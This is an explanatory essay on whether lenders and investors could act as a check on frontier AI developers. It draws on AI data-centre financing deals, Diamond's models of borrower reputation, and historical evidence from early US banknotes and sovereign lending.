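# Whether lenders and investors can act as a check on AI developers

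## What would it mean for financiers to check an AI developer?

Training and running a large artificial intelligence (AI) model takes compute, meaning specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. In *Financing the Data Center Boom*, the lawyers Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues (2026) put the cost of an AI data centre, including its chips and servers, at $21 million to $31 million per megawatt of capacity. Companies now plan sites of one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), which would cost $21 billion to $31 billion each at that rate.

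Few companies have that much money available, so frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the most capable level, depend in part on other people's money. Some raise it themselves, while others rent AI chips from a company that raised it. That company may be a hyperscaler, which is one of the largest cloud companies, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. Or it may be a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out. Alphabet and Meta also build their own models.

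By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures reported in Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) points out that this count omits some private placements, so the true total is higher. Seven large technology firms have also taken on more than $3 trillion of future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees that do not appear as debt. The Fed warns against comparing the $3 trillion directly with the debt figure, because the $3 trillion is a maximum and does not account for how far off the payments are.

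If outsiders supply money on this scale, perhaps they could withhold it from a developer that behaved dangerously. A financier would be a check if it had the power and the will to stop, delay or set conditions on a safety-relevant purchase because of safety. A safety-relevant purchase is a purchase or lease of enough compute to train or run the most capable models. The motive matters because a refusal on other grounds gives developers no reason to be careful. For example, a bank that turns down a data centre because it doubts the rent will be paid slows the purchase, but it would also turn down a more careful developer with the same doubtful rent.

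### Who pays, and who can say no

A company that buys compute with its own cash needs no outsider's consent. Its board approves the spending, and shareholders read about it in the accounts. Hyperscalers long built this way. The OECD (2026) describes them as now shifting from internal cash to external funding, but the shift is partial. Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that bonds will pay for 35% of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2027, about the same share as in 2026. Bond buyers have no say over the other 65%, though some of that also comes from other outside funders.

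A company can also sell shares. Meta's financing plan of late 2026 combined $35 billion of stock sales with a programme to sell another $60 billion gradually at the market price (Protos, *AI companies rush to borrow cash as stocks crash*, 2026). A developer without a stock-market listing sells its shares in funding rounds, to venture funds or to its own suppliers, such as hyperscalers and chip makers. *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes a speech in which the Fed governor Michael Barr estimated that hyperscalers and chip makers hold over $100 billion of equity in AI labs and cloud start-ups. The start-ups spend much of this money on the investors' own chips and computing, which Barr calls circular financing. An equity investor can refuse to invest at each round. After investing, it has only the votes its shares carry, and a supplier that votes against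 a purchase of compute may lose a sale.

Corporate bonds are loans that a company divides into tradable pieces and sells to many investors, such as insurers and pension funds. Microsoft sold $25 billion of them in October 2026. When a company offers bonds, each investor decides whether to place an order and what return to ask for. Investors may not face a second decision for a long time, since most of the bonds that hyperscalers issued in 2025 run for more than five years, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. An ordinary corporate bond also funds the company as a whole, so a buyer can't decline to fund only the training cluster.

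Loans from banks and from private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to companies) give the lender more occasions to object. *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development*, a primer by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the usual sequence. A lender first finances construction with a fairly short loan, which it expects the project, not the parent company, to repay. Once the building is running and earning rent, the owner replaces that loan with a longer one, so the project needs a lender's agreement twice. Lenders to a company that owns several projects typically keep the right to approve important changes to the projects' main contracts, so they can also object between the two loans.

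The most elaborate method is a lease through a special purpose vehicle, a company set up for one transaction, which owns the asset and owes the debt. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the standard example. Meta and funds under the investment firm Blue Owl created a vehicle in which the funds hold 80% and Meta 20%. It raised about $2.5 billion from its owners and more than $27 billion in debt, which the bank Morgan Stanley assembled and the bond investor PIMCO anchored. The vehicle leases the campus to Meta, and the rent pays off the debt by 2049. Meta's accounts show its stake and its lease obligations but not the vehicle's debt, so BIS classes such deals as "shadow borrowing". Blue Owl, Morgan Stanley and the large bond buyers could each have refused to take part before the deal closed in October 2025. ArentFox Schiff's outline of the deal mentions no right for them to influence which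 models Meta trains there afterwards.

### Lenders and shareholders

A lender receives at most repayment with interest, however well the borrower does, while a shareholder's gain has no upper limit. If a company owes D and is worth V, the lender receives the smaller of V and D, and the shareholders receive V − D, or nothing if V is less than D.

Lenders and shareholders can want a company to take different risks. Suppose a company must repay $108 million in a year and can choose between two plans. A cautious plan will leave it worth $120 million for certain. A bold one will leave it worth either $250 million or nothing, with even odds. Under the cautious plan, the lender gets $108 million and the shareholders get $12 million. Under the bold plan, the lender gets $54 million on average and the shareholders get $71 million. The shareholders will want the bold plan, and a lender who expected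 this would refuse the loan or charge far more for it.

This gives lenders a reason to restrain a reckless developer, but only up to a point, because V is the value of the company. Harm to strangers lowers V only if courts, regulators or customers make the company pay for it, and once V reaches zero, neither lenders nor shareholders lose anything more from further harm. The distinction between lenders and shareholders is also less clear in AI than in textbooks. Neoclouds have borrowed heavily through convertible debt, which the lender may exchange for shares if the company does well. Protos lists $5.75 billion of it for Nebius in August 2026 and $4.2 billion for CoreWeave in September. Lenders who hold convertible debt share some of the shareholders' preference for the bold plan.

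### The terms of a loan

Lenders protect themselves in several ways, and a handful of terms recur throughout the subject.

Collateral is an asset that the lender may take if the borrower stops paying. In some AI loans, the collateral is the chips, but they age fast. Kohli and colleagues give an average life of around seven years and note that some people believe it could be as short as three.

A covenant is a borrower's promise in the loan agreement about its conduct, reporting or finances, and the lender gains rights if the borrower breaks it. For example, a company that owns data centres may promise to limit payouts to its shareholders while the debt is outstanding.

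A backstop is a third party's promise to cover part of a lender's loss. When the data-centre company TeraWulf sold bonds to build a site for the neocloud Fluidstack, Google agreed to guarantee Fluidstack's rent under certain conditions. In return, Google received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price.

The spread is the interest a borrower pays above a near-riskless rate, quoted in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The Hyperion debt carried a spread of about 225 basis points over US government bonds, which on $27 billion comes to roughly $600 million in the first full year.

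A credit default swap insures against a borrower's default, and its price shows how likely the market thinks default is. The price of five-year insurance on Oracle's debt reached a record 325 basis points in October 2026, or about $325,000 a year for every $10 million insured. Dividing the price by the share of the debt that would be lost in a default gives a rough yearly chance of default. If that share is 60%, a common assumption, Oracle's yearly chance of default is 5.4%. The true figure is probably lower, because sellers charge for bearing the risk on top of covering expected losses.

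### Four tests

A financier is a check on a developer only if it passes all four tests of power, information, motive and coordination.

A financier has power over a purchase if refusing to fund it would prevent, shrink or delay it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, a conceptual paper without data, Herrera (2026) counts control over finance among the sources of structural power over AI. A lender has less power when the borrower has other sources of money. A hyperscaler with large profits can build from its own cash, though more slowly, while a neocloud can hardly build at all without outside money. A lender also has less power when something other than money is holding the project up. Kohli and colleagues think this is usually the case, because the main constraint on data centres is the supply of electricity and a grid connection often takes years. A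 developer already facing that wait may lose nothing by spending a few extra months looking for a lender.

Information means that the financier can see conduct that bears on safety, such as how a developer tests its models before release, how it guards them against theft, and what it does when a test goes badly. A primer from ArentFox Schiff lists what lenders examine closely before construction: the main tenant's credit, the expected rent, the builder's record of finishing projects, access to electricity, and permits. The list leaves out safety, but this proves little by itself, because a primer is not a loan agreement and the terms of private loans are confidential. The structure of the deals also suggests that lenders don't see how developers handle safety. People who bought TeraWulf's bonds lent to a builder, which leases to a neocloud, which rents chips to its customers. A developer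 that trained a model there would be one more contract away.

A financier has a motive to check a developer if the developer's unsafe conduct would lose the financier money. The risk of default doesn't always provide that motive, since a developer can be dangerous and solvent for years. Unsafe conduct makes default more likely when an accident, or the fear of one, leads to lawsuits, lost customers or new rules. Investors do think about new rules. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, Reuters reported worries that tougher AI regulation would slow the building of data centres. But the protections that make lenders willing to lend also make them less attentive. When Google backs Fluidstack's rent, a bondholder has less reason to care what happens to Fluidstack or its customers.

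Coordination means that no other financier undoes the refusal, which is hard to achieve when money is plentiful. Investors ordered more of the hyperscalers' bonds in 2026 than the companies had to sell, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers' Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) describes lenders queuing to finance AI assets. The replacement may also be a different kind of lender. In the speech that Richter quotes, Barr observed that as weaker firms found it harder to sell bonds, they moved to loans against their data centres and chips, and larger companies often guaranteed the resale value of that collateral. If a bond buyer refuses, a chip maker that wants to protect a sale may therefore help the borrower get a loan elsewhere. Financiers do not need to agree among themselves if they all hesitate for the same reason. Late in 2026, some hesitated because of their exposure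 to AI debt, and, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*, companies shelved some planned bond offerings. For safety concerns to have the same effect, many lenders would have to reach the same judgement about a developer's conduct, using information that few of them now collect.

### Five ways of acting

A financier's bluntest option is to refuse to provide money in the first place. It can instead charge more, set conditions, monitor the developer or sell its holdings.

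If lenders charge more, the developer still decides what to do and may simply pay. One extra percentage point on the Hyperion debt would have cost about $270 million in the first year, compared with the $135 billion to $145 billion that Meta expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. Charging more can still influence conduct if lenders do it only to careless developers, because a developer could then save money by taking more care. Raising rates for every AI borrower doesn't create that incentive.

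Lenders set conditions through covenants, which could in principle cover safety as readily as cash reserves. A private credit fund that negotiates alone with a borrower can ask for unusual terms more easily than one bond buyer among hundreds. To enforce a covenant, the lender must be able to detect a breach and be willing to act on it, even when the borrower is paying on time.

The other four depend on knowledge gained through monitoring. Loan agreements commonly require borrowers to send regular reports, and lenders to a finished data centre track its rent and operating performance. Lenders therefore already have a way to get information from borrowers, but that information concerns repayment.

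Anyone who holds a developer's tradable bonds or shares can sell them. Selling takes no money from the developer, because another investor buys the bond or share. If enough holders sell, the price falls and the next buyers demand a higher return. This matters to a developer that must raise more money within months, but very little to one that has already raised what it needs for several years.

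## How does a repayment record discipline a borrower?

A company that expects to need another loan has a reason to repay its current one. Its reputation is what lenders can infer about it as a borrower from its track record, the observed history of its repayments and defaults. If a poor reputation would make the next loan more expensive or unavailable, the company may turn down a gamble today even though no lender is monitoring it.

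A new entrant seeking finance has little or no track record, so it has little reputation to lose. Its lenders face two problems. Adverse selection is the difficulty of telling good borrowers from bad before lending. Moral hazard is the borrower's temptation to take more risk once it has the money, as with the shareholders who preferred the bold plan in the earlier example. In *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, Diamond (1989) combined both problems in one model and worked out when a repayment record removes the temptation. For newcomers, it may do so only after several loans.

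### The borrowers, and what lenders know about them

In each period of the model, every borrower needs one dollar to carry out one project. There are three kinds of borrower:

- Safe borrowers have only a safe project, which returns G for certain. G is greater than r, the amount to which a dollar grows at the near-riskless rate.
- Risky borrowers have only a gamble, which returns B with probability π and otherwise nothing. B is greater than G, but the gamble returns less than r on average, so nobody would knowingly fund it.
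- Choosing borrowers can take either project, and they decide afresh each period.

Lenders know how common each kind of borrower is, but they can't tell which kind they are dealing with, which project it picks, or how much that project earns. A borrower could easily cheat a shareholder by hiding its profits, so the lenders use debt. Their contract lets them liquidate a borrower who pays less than the agreed amount. Liquidation destroys whatever the project produced, so every borrower who can pay does, and only those whose risky projects fail default.

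Two further assumptions make the record important. Borrowers start with nothing and can't save what they earn, so every project needs a new loan. Each lender stays in the market for a single period, so no lender builds a private relationship with a borrower. Only the public list of who defaulted and when carries over from one loan to the next.

### The price of a loan, and the end of credit

Lenders compete, so they ask for just enough to earn r on average. Suppose that 30% of newcomers are risky, nearly all the rest are safe, and borrowers who can choose are too few to affect the average. If gambles succeed 80% of the time, borrowers will repay 94% of first loans. With r at 1.05, lenders must ask for 1.05 ÷ 0.94, or about 1.117 per dollar lent. A safe borrower will never default but still pays 11.7% interest, which is 6.7 points more than it would pay if lenders could tell it apart from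 risky borrowers.

A borrower that defaults never gets another loan. Each lender refuses out of self-interest, so they don't need to agree on a boycott. Safe borrowers never default, so a defaulter must be risky or choosing. Lending to a risky borrower loses money on average. Lending to a known choosing borrower is no better, because it will gamble with its last loan when it has no future credit to lose. No lender who knows this will make that loan. The second-to-last loan then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out that loan and every earlier one, back to the present.

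As defaulters drop out, the remaining borrowers become a better group, and lenders can charge them less. Write f for the initial share of risky borrowers. With no choosing borrowers in the average, the face value owed per dollar in period t is:

r(π^(t−1)·f + 1 − f) / (π^t·f + 1 − f)

The bracket in the numerator is the share of the original borrowers who still have a clean record when period t begins. The bracket in the denominator is the share who will repay in that period. With the figures above, the face value is 1.117 in period 1, 1.107 in period 2, 1.082 in period 5 and 1.062 in period 10. By the tenth loan, a borrower with a clean record owes 5.5 cents less per dollar borrowed than a newcomer. A borrower who defaults once loses that advantage and all access to credit.

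### When a choosing borrower plays safe

The choice is easiest to see if the interest rate stays constant at the near-riskless level. Let V now stand for the value of being able to go on borrowing after the current loan. A borrower who plays safe earns G − r and keeps V. A borrower who gambles gets B − r and keeps V, but only if the gamble succeeds. Playing safe is therefore at least as good when G − r + V ≥ π(B − r + V), which rearranges to:

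V ≥ [π(B − r) − (G − r)] / (1 − π)

The numerator is the gamble's average extra profit in the current period, and the denominator is its chance of default. If G is 1.15 and B is 1.25, the gamble earns 16 cents on average and the safe project earns 10 cents. Gambling therefore brings in an extra 6 cents at a 20% risk of losing V, so future access to credit must be worth at least 30 cents to deter it.

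Whether playing safe is worth that much depends on the borrower's patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, d, the value today of a dollar received one period later. Playing safe for ever is worth d(G − r)/(1 − d). A borrower with a discount factor of 0.95 values it at 1.90, well above the 0.30 needed to deter gambling. A borrower with a discount factor of 0.70 values it at 0.23, and so gambles. The dividing line in this example is a discount factor of 0.75.

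Even a patient borrower gambles once it has few loans left to take. On the same figures, a borrower that has a discount factor of 0.95 and knows when it will stop borrowing plays safe until its last three loans and gambles on those. Diamond calls this stretch the endgame. It is a small part of a long enough series of loans, but a company that needs only two or three large loans would be in it from the start.

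Higher interest rates also weaken discipline in this model, because they leave a safe borrower less profit to protect. If r rises from 1.05 to 1.08, the dividing line moves from 0.75 to about 0.83, and some borrowers who used to play safe begin to gamble.

### Why newcomers may gamble first

A newcomer pays more than the near-riskless rate, which weakens its incentive to play safe in two ways. First, a borrower who plays safe always pays the interest, while a gambler pays it only when the gamble succeeds, so each extra cent of interest costs the safe borrower a full cent and the gambler 0.8 cents on average. Second, the newcomer expects to pay high rates on its next few loans too, which lowers V.

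The table shows a choosing borrower with a discount factor of 0.80 who faces the falling rates calculated above and has a long period of borrowing ahead.

| Loan | Risky borrowers among those with a clean record | Owed per dollar | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.117 | Gamble |
| 2 | 26% | 1.107 | Gamble |
| 3 | 22% | 1.097 | Gamble |
| 4 | 18% | 1.089 | Gamble |
| 5 | 15% | 1.082 | Play safe |
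| 10 | 5% | 1.062 | Play safe |

Of every 100 such borrowers, about 41 survive four gambles with a clean record. Although their character hasn't changed, they are model customers from then on, because the record they acquired by luck has become valuable enough to protect.

This pattern appears only under particular conditions. In the example, the discount factor must be between 0.75 and about 0.84. Less patient borrowers gamble on every loan, and more patient ones play safe from the first. Diamond finds more generally that borrowers gamble first and behave later only if future profits are neither very small nor very large. The pattern also requires a substantial share of risky borrowers at the start. If there are hardly any, newcomers pay close to the riskless rate, and if reputation can discipline them at all, it does so immediately. The model shows that new borrowers may be the most dangerous,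 but evidence from actual markets is needed to establish whether they are.

Sometimes newcomers get no loans at all. If many of them can choose between safe and risky projects, and lenders expect them to gamble, lenders must charge everyone more. Suppose 30% of newcomers are risky, 40% are safe and 30% can choose. If those who can choose gamble, lenders must charge $1.193 per dollar lent to break even, but a safe project returns only $1.15. Safe borrowers couldn't repay that much, so nobody lends. On these figures, lending stops once lenders expect more than about 43% of newcomers to gamble.

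Lenders can start with small loans, which is less drastic than closing the market. *Small Firms, Borrowing Constraints, and Reputation* (Martinelli, 1995) uses a similar model in which loan sizes vary. The temptation to gamble grows with the size of the current loan, while what a firm loses by defaulting depends on the loans still to come. New firms therefore begin with small loans at high rates and borrow more as their record lengthens. With the same figures as before, Martinelli's formula gives a firm with a discount factor of 0.80 loans of 69%, 79%, 88% and 96% of the full amount, and then a full loan. The firm that would have gambled on four full loans plays safe on every loan at these sizes. However, sound new firms have to invest less than they profitably could.

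### What a clean record leaves out

Lenders see only whether a borrower defaulted, so a borrower who gambled four times and won each time has the same record as one who never gambled. Each repayment is weak evidence of prudence because most gambles succeed. After the first repayment in the example, the chance that a borrower is risky falls only from 30% to about 26%.

Lenders' inability to see which project a borrower chose also allows a gambler to reform. If they could see it, a single gamble would expose the borrower as a choosing borrower, and it could never again pass for a safe one. A borrower with no reason to choose the safe project on its first loan would therefore never gain one later. Diamond calls this the main difference between his model and earlier theories of reputation, in which everyone could observe what a person did.

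A more serious limit is that "risky" in the model refers only to the chance that the lender won't get its money back. An AI developer that was dangerous but solvent would therefore build up a spotless record and borrow at falling rates.

### Monitoring before a record exists

When the repayment record doesn't reveal which project a borrower has chosen, a lender can pay to inspect it. Diamond (1991) added this option to his model in *Monitoring and Reputation*. Inspection has a fixed cost and, with some probability, catches a choosing borrower who has picked the gamble. That borrower then gets no loan in that period or later. Diamond interprets monitored loans as bank loans, since one bank can inspect a borrower more cheaply than hundreds of bondholders can. Unmonitored debt corresponds to bonds or commercial paper, which is short-term debt that companies sell directly to investors.

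Even poor monitoring can make a large difference. In the constant-rate example, suppose monitoring catches only one gambler in five and costs one cent per dollar lent, which the lender adds to the interest. Future credit then has to be worth only about 0.09, instead of 0.30, for a choosing borrower to play safe. The impatient borrower with a discount factor of 0.70, whom reputation alone never restrained, values its future credit at 0.21 even after paying for the monitoring, so it plays safe. The lender recovers its cent as long as choosing borrowers make up at least about 5% of its customers.

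Monitoring deters a borrower only if the borrower has something to lose by being caught. Diamond uses this to derive how borrowing varies with credit rating. Highly rated borrowers sell bonds, because their reputation restrains them without monitoring. Borrowers with middling ratings use banks, because they have enough to lose for monitoring to change their behaviour but not enough to behave well without it. Borrowers with very poor ratings have so little to lose that they gamble even when a bank is watching. Monitoring them only lets the bank weed out those it catches, and lenders may decide that this isn't worth the cost.

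A successful company borrows from banks while it is new, builds a record under their supervision, and moves to unmonitored bonds once the record is good enough. Higher interest rates or worse prospects for profit can return it to bank loans, because they reduce the value of a good reputation.

Very good monitoring can also weaken the deterrent to gambling. Suppose inspection is so cheap and accurate that a bank can profitably lend even to a borrower it knows is tempted to gamble. A borrower caught gambling then loses the current loan but can borrow again next period under supervision. With this smaller penalty, the borrower in some cases gambles despite the monitoring.

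### When a bad record stops mattering

A repayment record disciplines a borrower only if lenders refuse borrowers with bad records, or at least charge them heavily. Lenders will be less strict if they expect to get their money back regardless. Economists use the term "pledgeable" for the part of a project's returns that a borrower can credibly promise to financiers. Stronger legal protection for investors, for example, makes more of the return pledgeable because it is harder for managers to divert money to themselves.

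Asano (2016), in *Reputation acquisition in imperfect financial markets*, added imperfections of this kind to Diamond's 1989 model and found that discipline collapses as pledgeability increases and interest rates decline over time. This suggests that reputation may not restrain borrowers in a boom, when interest rates are low and lenders feel well protected.

A companion model in Asano (2016), *Managerial Reputation, Risk-Taking, and Imperfect Capital Markets*, suggests why. A manager invests other people's money, and investors see the results before deciding how much to provide for the next project, which needs a minimum sum to go ahead. When little of the return can be credibly promised to investors, a manager who has failed can't raise that sum, so managers fear failure and pass over investments worth making. When much of it can be promised, even a manager who has failed can raise the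 minimum, which Asano likens to insurance against a bad reputation. Because a spectacular success also attracts far more money, managers gamble.

Diamond's example roughly illustrates how low interest rates and pledgeability combine. Suppose a successful gamble returned 1.30 instead of 1.25, for an average of 1.04. With r at 1.05, no lender would fund a known gambler. With r at 1.03, a lender could demand 1.29 per dollar and break even, so a default would no longer end a borrower's access to credit. But if lenders could collect only 90% of the return, they would receive at most 0.94 on average and would still refuse. This arithmetic is much simpler than Asano's analysis, and it doesn't by itself produce a collapse, since a defaulter who must pay 29% interest still loses a great deal. But it shows that the threat of exclusion depends on lenders' expected losses, which can disappear without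 any change in the borrower's conduct.

Lukyanov (2025), in *Collateral and Reputation in a Model of Strategic Defaults*, finds that owning a physical asset can make a borrower keener to build a reputation for honesty, even though a lender who can seize collateral has less need of a good record. Unlike Diamond's borrowers, his can choose to default when they are able to pay. Whether security for the lender weakens or supports reputation therefore depends on what the borrower is tempted to do and whether it risks losing something of its own.

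Discipline can also fail in many companies at once. In Ordoñez (2013), *Fragility of reputation and clustering of risk-taking*, lenders judge a surviving firm partly by how many similar firms defaulted. Survival improves a firm's reputation somewhat when most similar firms were prudent, but not when most of them gambled, because lenders then attribute it to luck. Each firm's reason to be careful thus depends on how careful it expects the others to be. A small change in economic conditions can cause a whole group of firms to switch from prudence to gambling.

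In Ordoñez's model, firms with middling and good reputations can start taking risks together. Firms with poor reputations already take risks more readily, because they have little to lose and can't improve their standing much by surviving. In normal times, middling firms hold back because a good result would raise their reputation a great deal, and firms with good reputations hold back because they have valuable credit to protect. Ordoñez shows that these motives stop restraining firms under similar conditions. A lender who relies on good records may therefore find that many of its most trusted borrowers start to gamble at the same time, before any of them has defaulted.

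## What happened to first-time borrowers in earlier markets?

In Diamond's models, a newcomer pays more to borrow than an otherwise identical established borrower until it has built a record, and lenders may watch it more closely in the meantime. Banks in the United States before the Civil War are a good test of these predictions, because many of them were new, they all issued much the same kind of debt, and newspapers printed its price.

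### New banks and their notes

Between 1837 and 1863, the federal government issued no paper money, so banks issued their own. Gorton (2013), in *The Development of Opacity in U.S. Banking*, describes how the system worked. A banknote was in effect an interest-free loan to the issuing bank, and its holder could exchange it for gold or silver at any time. Around 1,500 of these currencies circulated at once.

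A bank's notes were worth their face value near the bank but traded at a discount farther away, because the holder had to travel to redeem them and the bank might fail in the meantime. A $10 note from a Boston bank bought $9.50 worth of goods in New York if the discount was 5%. Brokers traded the notes, and papers called bank note reporters, most of them monthly, listed the discounts for shopkeepers. One published in Philadelphia covered 3,089 banks.

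Gorton (1996), in *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Note Markets*, compared banks that first issued notes between 1838 and 1860 with banks that already had a credit history. Discounts also varied with distance and state banking rules, so location matters in the comparison. Gorton found that the market discounted a new bank's notes more heavily than those of other banks in the same place. This extra discount shrank as the new bank showed that it could redeem its notes.

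These discounts cover only the time it takes to get back to the bank, so they can look small beside an annual interest rate. Suppose the journey takes ten days and a failed bank pays nothing. An extra discount of 1% then compensates for a 1% chance of failure within ten days, or about 31% over a year.

The extra discount also rewarded people for checking on new banks. Suppose an established bank's notes trade at 2% below face value, and those of a new bank in the same town at 4%. Someone who buys notes with a face value of $1,000 and takes them back gains $20 at the established bank and $40 at the new one, for the same journey. New banks could therefore expect more people to come asking for gold, and one that had issued too many notes would run out of gold sooner. Noteholders only had to ask for their money, and didn't need to inspect the bank's loans as the lender does in Diamond's monitoring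 model.

Gorton concludes that this explains why "wildcat banking", the issuing of far more notes than a bank could redeem, did not plague the period. The prices alone don't fully support that conclusion. A falling discount shows that noteholders learned which banks were sound, but it doesn't show that any bank became more careful. In Diamond's model, rates can fall simply because risky borrowers default and drop out. Gorton observed the falling discount among surviving banks, so the same process could explain at least part of the decline. The threat of redemption is better evidence of discipline, because a bank that expects noteholders to redeem their notes has to keep gold. But many states also required banks to back their notes with government bonds, which would have limited overissue too.

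The evidence from banknote prices is also mixed. Gorton's *The Enforceability of Private Money Contracts, Market Efficiency, and Technological Change* used old travellers' guides to estimate the time and cost of a trip from Philadelphia to the places where the notes were issued. It found that travel costs explained only part of the discounts on the notes, which also reflected each bank's risk of default. Weber's *Were U.S. State Banknotes Priced as Securities?* (2005) used discounts from four cities and found that notes were worth more when their bank was redeeming them than when it was not. But prices followed the cost of redemption only loosely, and some notes from distant banks traded at full value.

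Many of the notes on a broker's list may rarely have changed hands. Bodenhorn (2023), in *The Extent of the Market for Early American Bank Notes*, examined the records of a small broker and the notes that banks held from other banks. Most notes stayed within about 50 miles of the issuing bank, and few travelled as far as 200, so a Philadelphia price for a note from much farther away may be based on very few trades. This casts more doubt on the size of the newcomers' discount than on its existence, because a new bank and its established neighbour were equally far from Philadelphia.

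*Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets*, the working-paper version of Gorton's study, reports that noteholders could judge new banks more precisely as the telegraph and the railway spread. Looking up a discount for every note was still a nuisance, and after the Civil War a federal tax drove private notes out of use.

Anyone could once see the price of a bank's debt in a public market. Then customers moved to bank deposits and cheques, and the job of monitoring banks passed to clearing houses, where banks settled cheques with one another. The members were a small group of creditors with a right to inspect, and they had a strong motive to monitor one another because on any given day one might owe another a large sum. Gorton recounts that the clearing houses set capital requirements and audited their members, but kept the results secret.

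### A record with one bank

The same banks also had to judge their own new borrowers. Unlike the lenders in Diamond's model, a real bank may deal with a customer for years and remember their past dealings.

Wang's *Paying Back to Borrow More* studied every loan that the Plymouth Bank in New England made between 1803 and 1832. It found that borrowers with little collateral established their creditworthiness by dealing with the bank repeatedly. Bodenhorn's *Short-Term Loans and Long-Term Relationships* found that credit became cheaper as a relationship lengthened and that banks asked long-standing customers for fewer personal guarantees. Those customers were also more likely to obtain new terms when credit was scarce. A borrower who defaults could lose these benefits even if no other lender hears of it. However, a bank that waives a guarantee can no longer claim that money from someone else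 if the borrower defaults.

### Governments without a record

A lender to a government has less protection than a lender to a company. No bankruptcy court can wind up a country, and a lender can seize few of its assets. Whether the government repays therefore depends largely on whether it wants to.

Investors gave untested governments worse terms than established ones, and access to credit changed as borrowers built up a record (Tomz 2007). In *The Puzzle of Cooperation in International Debt*, the introductory chapter of *Reputation and International Cooperation*, Tomz argues that governments repay mainly to protect their reputation with investors. The book tests this against rival explanations using evidence from three centuries, including archives in nine countries, data on all sovereign borrowers, bond yields in eighteenth-century Amsterdam, records of military disputes, and interviews.

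In Tomz's account, investors don't know how committed a government is to repaying. The review *Debt Default and History* describes how they form a belief about that commitment, revise it as they watch what the government does, and lend accordingly. A government's standing changes most when it does something investors didn't expect.

A simplified example with two kinds of government shows why. In a recession, a committed government repays 90% of the time and an uncommitted one 30%. In good years both nearly always repay, so investors learn almost nothing from repayment then. The table shows how, after a recession, investors should revise their belief about which kind a government is.

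| Chance of being committed, before the recession | After repayment | After default |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 2% |
| 50% | 75% | 13% |
| 90% | 96% | 56% |

Repaying does little for a trusted government's reputation, because investors expect it, but defaulting does great damage. A distrusted government can improve its reputation considerably by repaying when investors expect a default. On this view, a long run of easy repayments is weak evidence that a borrower is reliable, and a newcomer that has borrowed only during a boom remains largely untested.

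In Tomz's account, governments can also recover from a default, while in Diamond's, borrowers who default never get another loan. Tomz's account fits the historical record better on this point, because lenders have shut out defaulting governments for a time but almost never permanently.

Tomz found surprisingly little evidence that creditors enforced repayment by threatening military action, imposing trade sanctions or agreeing among themselves to cut off defaulters. This fits Diamond's model, in which lenders refuse to lend to a defaulter without having to agree on a boycott.

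### Paying for a past default

A government that has defaulted usually pays a higher spread when it borrows again. Lenders may expect another default, and they may also add a surcharge for the old one, beyond what the risk justifies. Such a surcharge would deter default more strongly, because it would make defaulting costly even for a borrower whose prospects haven't changed.

Benczur and Ilut (2014), in *Evidence for Relational Contracts in Sovereign Bank Lending*, tried to separate the effect of a country's repayment record from that of a loan's risk, using bank loans to developing countries between 1973 and 1981. They measured a country's record by its past arrears (payments it had failed to make on time) and each loan's risk by the arrears that followed. Lenders couldn't know those later arrears when they set the price, so the researchers estimated the predictable part from what lenders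 could know, such as the country's debts and reserves.

Suppose low reserves raise expected losses by one percentage point and the spread by 40 basis points. If a bad record also raises expected losses by one point but raises the spread by 70 basis points, the extra 30 are a surcharge for the record itself. This calculation assumes that low reserves affect the spread only by making default more likely.

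Benczur and Ilut found that most of the effect of past arrears was a surcharge. *The Role of Credit History in Sovereign Bank Lending* (2007), an earlier version of their study, put the surcharge at 32 to 56 basis points for certain countries with extremely poor records, compared with an average spread of 133 basis points. On a loan of $100 million, that is $320,000 to $560,000 a year. In the later version, they calculated that the surcharge is enough to make a government repay on time if it values a dollar next year at 89 cents or more today. A government that values it at less would still be tempted to default.

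The estimate is less secure than these figures suggest. The researchers began with 757 loan contracts, but after they averaged them by country and year and dropped cases with missing data, the 2007 version had 149 observations from 36 countries. The result also depends on measuring past arrears in dollars. When the researchers divided arrears by outstanding debt, which seems at least as reasonable, the effect of a bad record usually became negative or statistically insignificant. Arrears from the previous three years had no significant effect either, although recent arrears ought to be a strong warning of more. The researchers suggest that banks allowed a grace period.

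Such a surcharge is also hard to sustain in a competitive market, because a rival bank could offer the same country a cheaper loan and still make a profit. Either lenders must be acting together, or something must keep the borrower with its existing lenders. This seems at odds with Tomz, who found little collusion. The two findings may be compatible, since banks that lend jointly can agree on a price more easily than scattered bondholders can, and charging a defaulter more is different from refusing to lend to it.

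Banks were much less successful at judging how much they stood to lose. Countries that later fell into arrears paid somewhat more to borrow before the debt crisis of 1982, so lenders had some idea which borrowers were dangerous. But the 2007 version finds that moving from a typical level of future arrears to one near the top of the range added only about 17 basis points to the interest rate.

### The borrowers missing from the data

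All of these prices come from borrowers who obtained credit. *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type* (Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh, 2012) showed how misleading this can be when comparing the terms on which democracies and autocracies borrow. Earlier studies had found that credit rating agencies, which grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay, gave democracies and autocracies in similar economic conditions much the same ratings.

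Those studies could include only rated countries. Between 1987 and 2003, Moody's or Standard & Poor's rated 67% of democracies and 17% of autocracies, where each country is counted once per year. The rated autocracies were an unusual group that included oil-rich kingdoms such as Kuwait and large emerging markets such as China. Over a longer period, their inflation averaged about 8%, compared with 28% for rated democracies. The earlier studies therefore compared a broad range of democracies with a few economically strong autocracies.

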